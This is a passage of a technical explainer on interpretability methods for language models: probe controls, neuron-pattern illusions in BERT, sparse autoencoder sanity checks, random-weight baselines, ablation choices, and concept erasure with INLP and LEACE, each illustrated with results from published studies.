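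The probes for object colour succeeded on 82% to 88% of new examples. Control probes, fitted after shuffling the colours among the objects, succeeded on 88% to 99%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that ignores the object and lists common colours will usually include the right one. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted object colour as decodable in all six models.

Most of the probes that learned their training examples failed on new ones. Of the 591 that reached at least 95% accuracy in training, 165 scored at least 50% on new inputs and 426 scored below 10%. Nadaf attributes the failures to memorisation.

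Some probe failures probably occur because the correct answer is missing from the probe's training labels. On the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the probes never found the past tense of a new verb, but the model's own output weights, applied to the activations at the best layer, ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 67% of verbs. Each verb has its own past tense, so the right answer for a new verb had probably never appeared as a label in the probe's training data. The probe would then have had no examples to learn that answer from, even if the activations contained it.

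### Low scores and unused properties

A low probe score is weak evidence that a property is absent from the model. The probe may have too few training examples, or the property may be at another layer or token position. The property may also take a form that a linear probe cannot read. For instance, a linear probe cannot read whether two activations, each 0 or 1, are equal, because no straight line separates the equal pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), from the unequal pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

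The choice of decoder can greatly affect accuracy. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, decoding with the model's output weights recovered a word's first letter in 8% of cases, while Nadaf's nonlinear probe recovered it in 91%. The probe's control reached 35%.

High probe accuracy on new examples, well above that of a suitable control, is good evidence that the property, or something that closely accompanies it in the study text, can be decoded from the activations. A linear probe decodes it using a weighted sum of the activations. Later layers can compute such sums too, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

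In character counting, the models seem to make little use of the information the probe finds. The probe could decode the correct count whether or not the model's answer was right, yet most of the models answered correctly at close to the chance rate of 33%.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues tested whether probes can decode properties that a model does not need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense did not help with the answer. Probes could still decode the property. Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors rather than from training on the task. In synthetic data where the property varied at random, probes also decoded it well above chance.

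Selectivity doesn't show whether a model uses a property. It depends only on the activations and the labels, so deleting every later layer would not change the selectivity. Model B in the parabola example never uses y, but a linear probe for y would still be highly selective, because a linear probe could not fit random labels for many points. A test of whether the model uses a property has to involve the model's output. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the information the probe found and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

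## Controls that change the text or replace the model

Before testing whether a model uses a property, researchers can check whether a finding is about the model. If the finding disappears when they repeat the analysis on other text, it probably described the first text more than the model. They can also replace the model with something that lacks its computation, such as static word vectors or a network with random weights. If the finding remains, it did not depend on that computation.

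Both checks apply the rule that a result supports a hypothesis only if that result would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a probe predicts sentiment from a trained model with 80% accuracy, when guessing would get 50%. If the same kind of probe gets 78% from networks with random weights, the comparison with guessing is misleading, because most of the accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

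### Patterns that depend on the study text

Researchers often interpret a neuron by running a large body of text through the model and reading the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took BERT's final-layer vector at the marker that opens the input, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence, and treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron.

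On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong general conclusion from it.

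Other neurons behaved similarly. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions. Nobody would expect a random direction to correspond to a concept, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron corresponds to one.

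Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar vectors, and each source occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along a direction often come from one neighbourhood at the edge of that region, so they resemble one another whatever the direction represents. A different source has different sentences at its edge. The annotators also contributed to the patterns, since some reported them much more readily than others.

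The same study distinguishes three ways a concept might be arranged. A global concept, such as mathematics, would become more common along some direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept would do so only within one kind of text. A local concept would form a cluster, with no direction along which it steadily becomes more common.

To look for global and dataset-level concepts, the researchers sorted the sentences from each source into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five groups in random order would show a steady trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed one, but only 1.6% had a trend in the same direction in all four sources.

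That is still far more than the roughly 0.06% of pairs that would agree in all four sources if the trends were unrelated, given the single-source rates. BERT therefore has some directions that keep their association with a word across very different texts, but fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one source held in all four. Trends appeared most often for common words such as "can" and "is", which give little information about a sentence's topic.

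A dataset-level direction is not necessarily an artefact, because a model could use the same direction for one purpose in questions and another in fiction. But it would be a mistake to claim, from a dataset of questions alone, that neuron 221 represents songs in general.

### Dictionaries that depend on their training text

Sparse autoencoders also depend on the text used to train them, because they learn their dictionary from a model's activations on a chosen corpus. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* how a feature's frequency in that corpus can determine whether the dictionary includes it. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. The most common direction was active in roughly one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

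They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with a dictionary of the right size. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

Real activations may differ, since the artificial directions were active independently of one another. But if dictionaries trained on language models have the same bias, one trained on web pages could lack an item for a property that appears mainly in conversations with a chatbot, even if the model represents it clearly. A researcher who finds no item for refusal, for example, should try a dictionary trained on conversations before concluding that the model doesn't represent refusal.

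### Places and dates in Llama-2

Static word vectors can replace the language model in many probing studies. A prominent example is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which decoded maps and timelines from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the models and recorded the residual stream at each name's last token. They then fitted linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a person's year of death. On held-out names, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 for places and 0.79 for years in the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, and 0.91 and 0.84 in the largest, with 70 billion. R² was much lower for locations within New York City, at most 0.36. They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

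They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country and no other information about location. A probe could multiply the direction for France by France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. It would place every French town at the centre of France, and the map would look accurate. But the geography would come from the coordinates used to fit the probe, because the model would represent only which country each town is in.

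To test this, they fitted probes without any places from one country, then used the probes to predict where those places are. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted positions lie closer to its true location than its own predicted position does, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

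The probes usually put a country left out of their training data in the correct direction relative to other places, but not at the correct coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, because a model with features for regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

They also intervened on individual neurons in the smallest model. Setting one neuron to different values changed the model's predicted decade of publication for a song, a film and a book. Setting another to zero damaged predictions most where a climate classification or a temperature came next in the text. These neurons affect the output, and their activations vary with date or place, but the experiments do not show that the model uses the whole map or timeline that a probe can recover.

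### The same probes on word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probing of places and historical figures with static word vectors from word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name as a whole.

With the original split into training and test names, these averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B gave 0.87 and 0.78, close to the original results, and Pythia-2.8B gave 0.74 and 0.70. Word associations can therefore account for much of the probes' success, but the language models do considerably better.

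Part of the gap comes from ambiguous names. An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two towns or two people with the same name, or identify the person meant by a combination of common names. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles connected to it by links. The table compares results for the places and people that have such a vector. The within-group columns give the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting the average for each country or century, so 0 means the probe cannot order items within a group.

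| Vectors | R², places (latitude / longitude) | Within country | Median error, km | R², year of death | Within century | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
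| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

Once the identity of the place or person is known, static vectors have about the same R² as Pythia for places and come very close to Llama's R² for year of death. For places, however, Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors. R² is calculated from squared errors, which give large errors more weight, so Pythia is probably closer for most places but makes some very large mistakes.

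R² also depends little on detail within a country. A predictor that always gives the average coordinates of a place's country reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For historical figures, predicting from the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Scores as high as Llama's therefore don't require a map finer than countries or a timeline finer than centuries.

Word associations are well suited to this coarse sorting because places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours. They also contain less obvious clues to location. The GloVe vectors of places further east are more similar to those of British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors of places further west are more similar to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

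The low within-country correlations may understate what the language models represent. Differences within countries make up only 3% to 4% of the variation in coordinates, so a probe fitted to the whole world gains little by predicting them. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe's within-country correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama's activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about location within a country, and GloVe's averaged vectors contain only part of it.

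The probe did much worse when larger blocks of data were left out of its training. When each continent was left out in turn, every kind of vector gave a negative R², meaning that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average coordinates. This test is harder than leaving out one country because the probe also loses all the neighbouring countries. When blocks of historical time were left out, the word vectors and article vectors again gave a negative R². The language models did slightly better than guessing the average, with an R² of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama.

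Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world. The article vectors have an advantage because someone has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out what the name refers to. They also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the place names. Averaging Llama's input vectors over all the tokens in a name gives scores close to those of static vectors, so most of Llama's advantage over static vectors must come from processing the name through its layers. The largest model in the comparison was also only a tenth the size of the largest that Gurnee and Tegmark tested.

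The comparison does show that accurate decoding on new names alone cannot distinguish a map from a collection of word associations. A better test would use places whose described location conflicts with what their names suggest. Barenholtz applied the same control to claims about pain and emotion in language models, and static vectors again reproduced much of the decoding. None of these comparisons bears directly on Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments with individual neurons, which changed the model's output.

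### Random weights in place of trained ones

Replacing a language model with word vectors tests whether word associations are enough to produce the result. Randomizing the model's weights while keeping its architecture tests whether the result depends on training.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. The researchers randomised the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the maps. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps at every stage. Their maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned, because randomising all the layers had erased it.

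Simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change. Some other methods gave maps that looked right but had lost their meaning. One of these multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so a black background, where the pixel value is zero, stays at zero whatever the weights are, and the outline of the object remains visible. But the signs in the map, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the decision, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the randomisation began.

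Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as though it supported the classification. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces very similar pictures. People judging these pictures by eye could easily mistake the outline of an object for an explanation of the network's decision.

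*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning this comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, found parts of the brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. Testing 200 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold produces about ten false positives on average.

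The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove these weak correlations. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to explain as coincidence. A random network still responds differently to "wonderful" and "dreadful", so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews.

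For such cases the paper recommends comparing the trained model with many randomised versions of it. If B randomised networks are analysed in the same way, and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

If all 20 randomised networks score lower than the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. When applied to probes, the test eliminates some apparent discoveries and makes many other effects look much smaller.

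The choice of what to randomise determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether the result depends on training. Keeping the trained input vectors and randomising the later layers tests whether those vectors are enough to produce the result. Rotating the activations at random tests whether the result depends on individual neurons, much as the random directions in BERT did.

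Beating a random network is only a minimum requirement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations often fit the same measurements equally well, and a low p-value does not help choose between them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same control casts doubt on the usual scores for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: one with the model's weights from before training, one with every weight redrawn at the scale of the trained weights, and one with every weight redrawn except the trained token vectors.

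To score a dictionary, they sampled 100 of its items. For each item, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description, such as "words for family members". A language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the item. A high score means the description predicts when the item is active.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, so the score is more informative there. In another control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of "the" had nothing in common. Scores then fell to nearly chance. An above-chance score therefore seems to require consistent input, but not a network that has learned to use that input.

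One reply is that the dictionaries may be describing the random networks correctly. A random network still transforms its input, and the transformation can preserve the structure of the text. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few active features,

x = Dz + noise,

where the columns of D are the features' directions and z, which is mostly zeros, gives their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

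Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The same few features are active at the same strengths, but their directions are now the columns of WD. A sparse autoencoder may be able to find these new directions. If one corresponds to the token "Paris", it will be easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with a nonlinear step may even make such structure easier to extract.

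Similar scores therefore show a weakness in the metric. They do not show that the trained model's features are unreal, or that its dictionary contains the same kinds of item as the random networks' dictionaries. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they measured how many different tokens activated each item. In the trained model, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, items tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

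### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which items are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which gives each item a direction. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move, but only within about 37° of their random starting points (cosine similarity at least 0.8).

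The table gives results for one leading kind of sparse autoencoder, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with about 160 items active per token. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one item | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
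| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how accurately the single best item identifies a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of the more than 70,000 items will match a property by chance, which helps explain why the frozen dictionaries do so well. On a separate measure of how well descriptions predict an item's activity, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the one with the constrained decoder scored 0.88.

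For the editing score, the researchers set some of the items active for a word such as "Paris" to their values for "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the constrained and frozen dictionaries match fully trained ones on these measures, so high scores do not prove that a dictionary has found meaningful features. Their numbers support a somewhat weaker claim.

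The constraint still leaves the decoder room for substantial learning. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. The constraint allows the direction to move 37° towards the feature, which raises the similarity to about 0.6. The good scores in the second row therefore do not show that random directions would do as well. Under a tighter limit, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

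The editing score also has a high floor, because an edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts intact and so should score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance in the activations and identified properties no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained dictionary of the same kind scored 0.527. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is much closer to 0.5 than to the trained dictionary's 0.72.

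Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen or constrained version. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. Training usually helps, but the advantage on probing is often so small that a good probing score alone is weak evidence of what the dictionary learned.

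Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of sparse autoencoder train the three partly random versions on the same data and report the gap on each measure separately.

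## Removing a property and measuring the effect

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see how the output changes, a method called ablation. In the parabola example, setting the activation for y to zero changed model A's output but not model B's. Ablation is harder to interpret in a language model, because the result depends on what replaces the removed property and on how the removal affects the rest of the network.

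### Ablating a component

The simplest target is a single component, such as a neuron or an attention head. A layer's attention part contains several heads, each of which copies its own selection of information from other token positions. Later layers still need some number from an ablated component, so the researcher has to supply one. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. It asks how the model performs if the component adds nothing to the residual stream.
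- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. It asks how much the model depends on the way that output varies from input to input.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random. It asks what happens if the component responds to the wrong text.

The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three heads each write one number, later layers transform each number, and the model's output is the sum of the results. The table gives the average squared change in the output when a researcher ablates one head.

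| What the head writes | What later layers add to the output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | The number | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | The number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | Its square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the head in the second row passes on information about the input, but zero ablation makes the constant head look a hundred times more important. Under mean ablation, the last two heads look equally important because each one's output is replaced with 0, the average of +1 and −1. Neither head ever writes 0, and its square is 0 instead of 1, which is wrong for every input.

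When later layers simply add a head's number to the output, the average squared change in the output is the variance plus the square of the mean under zero ablation, the variance under mean ablation, and twice the variance under resample ablation. Zero and mean ablation should therefore agree when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern for units linked to grammatical rules. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the five models whose average activations were near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero.

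The last column of the table uses a fourth method, optimal ablation (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*), which replaces the component's output with the constant that damages the model's predictions least. Li and Janson distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", in which the replacement feeds misleading information to later layers. A replacement chosen without regard to the input does at least as much damage on average as the best constant, so any extra damage must come from spoofing.

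In their test, spoofing accounted for most of the damage from zero, resample and mean ablation. The test used GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

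Simple programming errors can matter even more. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines an easy mistake in the code for zeroing a head, which is to apply the zeroing after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty code's results had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

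Ablating random components as a control helps show whether an effect is specific to the selected ones. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero-ablating five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on a set of mathematics problems by about 41%, and mean-ablating them reduced it by about 36%. Ablating five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

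### Erasing a property from the activations

Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, and a property may be spread over many components. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the property itself. They first confirm that a linear probe can decode it, then alter the activations until no linear probe can, and pass the altered activations to the rest of the model. If predictions get worse, they compare the drop in performance with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions.

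They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which had to predict each word of a text. BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction, random directions erased | Word prediction, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
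| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could decode where phrases start, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt performance.

They also hid each word from BERT, so that it had to rely on context. Accuracy was then 57%, and erasing part of speech reduced it to 33%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This makes sense because there are few determiners and thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech narrows down a hidden determiner much more than a hidden noun.

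### Two ways to erase

Elazar and colleagues erased properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method fits a linear probe with weights W, then removes the part of every activation vector h that affects the probe's output, so that Wh = 0. A new probe may still predict the property from what remains, so the method repeats both steps until a probe does barely better than always predicting the most common label.

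This procedure can remove information the model needs along with the property. In the earlier example, the two activations were h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is the property. Suppose n is something else the model needs. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, so the first round removes that combination and leaves only the sum, y + 2n. A second probe can still guess y from the sum better than chance, so the second round removes the sum too, leaving neither y nor n.

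Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a method that removes a property with the smallest possible change to the activations. It rests on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because the usual penalties for a probe's errors are convex. With a convex penalty, a linear probe's average penalty is at least as large as it would be if each activation were replaced by the average for its class. If those averages are equal, the probe would then give the same output for every class, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

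The formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation. Here W stands for a rescaling that makes the activations vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all linear transformations with an added constant that achieve the guarantee, this one moves the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. Applied to the example, it subtracts h₁ − h₂ from h₁ and leaves h₂ alone. Both activations then equal n, so y has gone and n is intact.

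Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's 768-dimensional representations with LEACE removed 17 independent dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict the tags slightly better than by always guessing the most common one. The methods also gave different results for where the tags matter most, since erasing them did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

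A property can survive LEACE in a form that only a nonlinear step can read. For example, if one class always has the value 0 and the other has +1 or −1 equally often, the averages are equal, but squaring the value separates the classes perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee holds for the data as a whole and not within subgroups. If plural words score high on some direction when they are subjects and low when they are objects, the two effects can cancel in the overall average, but a later layer that distinguishes subjects from objects could still tell whether a word is plural.

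### What the random-direction control shows

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection removes, in one step, the directions between each class's average and the average of the other classes. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before erasure.

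| Method | What was erased | Grammatical relations (41 labels) | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Property | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| INLP | Random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | Property | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Mean projection | Random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | Property | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| LEACE | Random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

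With INLP, the random control did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so those experiments cannot show that BERT uses the property. The control did more damage because INLP needed so many directions, 779 for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 tags. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing. Removing INLP's own directions takes away less because they overlap. In a version of the experiment with hidden words, 738 of them removed only 425 independent dimensions.

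LEACE and mean projection removed 41, 45 and 12 directions. Removing the same number of random directions lowered word-prediction accuracy by less than half a percentage point. LEACE and mean projection lowered it by more, which is good evidence that word prediction depends on something in the erased directions. However, their estimates of how much it depends on them are much lower than the original study's. Erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study and by 4 points with LEACE.

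The random control is still too lenient because activations vary little along a typical random direction, so removing one changes them less than removing a direction that encodes something prominent. With the words hidden, the activations had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.89 after LEACE erased grammatical relations, compared with 0.97 after random directions were removed. A stricter control would erase another property that accounts for as much of the variation.

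Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer, so that later layers could not rebuild what an earlier erasure had removed. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that does not adjust for correlations among the activations raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting from token frequencies alone. Using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

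### Damage that does not come from the property

Removing a property can harm a model that does not use it. One reason is that the eraser removes more than it needs to, as INLP did with n. Belrose and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, who showed in theory and by experiment that INLP damages useful parts of the activations that are unrelated to the erased concept.

Even a perfect linear eraser can make a model appear to use a property it ignores, if that property is correlated with one the model does use. Suppose one activation holds the property z and another holds q. Each property is +1 or −1, and they agree on 90% of inputs. The model outputs q and ignores z. Because q partly predicts z, LEACE has to change the second activation to q − 0.8z so that linear probes can't detect z. On the 90% of inputs where the properties agree, the output shrinks to a fifth of its original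 size, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses z.

Elazar and colleagues also ran a control that gives the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains its final step. Performance recovered for part of speech, which means the labels were enough to make up for the damage. But the control would miss the error in this example, because a model that receives z can add 0.8z back and recover q. Fitting the eraser on text in which z and q vary independently would avoid the error, because LEACE would then remove z and leave q unchanged.

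An ablation also does damage when it pushes activations outside their normal range. All components share the residual stream, so a replacement value unlike any that later layers have received can disrupt components unrelated to the ablated one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is so aggressive. To reduce a model to the parts needed for one task, it had to keep more components when it set the rest to zero than when it set them to their means.

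### Components that compensate

The opposite error is to conclude that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect. Suppose a model answers correctly if two heads together write at least 1 to the residual stream. The first head normally writes 1, and the second writes 1 only when the first has not. Removing the first head doesn't change the answer, because the second head replaces its contribution.

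| Heads ablated | First head writes | Second head writes | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

Suppose one attention head normally performs a function and a second head takes over if the first is removed. Ablating them one at a time suggests that neither matters, because either head is enough. Ablating both together would reveal the backup, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs to test, and a function might have more than one backup.

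Something similar happens in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named person plays. It compared each attention layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that score when the later layers can respond.

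For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After some ablations, a later attention layer increased its contribution, which is the Hydra effect of the title. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

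Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used a broad sample of ordinary text instead of factual prompts and found that models from several families compensate for the removal of individual attention heads. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Part of the compensation comes from normalization. Before a model turns its final residual stream into next-token scores, it divides the vector by its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a score of 20, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes the vector about 2% smaller. The score becomes 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89, a fall of only 0.11, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing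 and Nanda estimate that this rescaling can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They suggest holding the divisor fixed during ablation and avoiding zero ablation, because it changes the vector's size most.

In other cases the small effect is correct. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Ablation measures this net contribution, while the direct effect of 1 is misleading. Such cancellation is common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two unrelated vectors with that many dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. The pattern is absent early in training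 and grows stronger as training continues.

Models can also recover a property after researchers erase it from one layer, so erasing it there does not guarantee that the model has to do without it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, part-of-speech probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers presumably recovered it from nonlinear traces or from related information.

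### Decodable properties and the training loss

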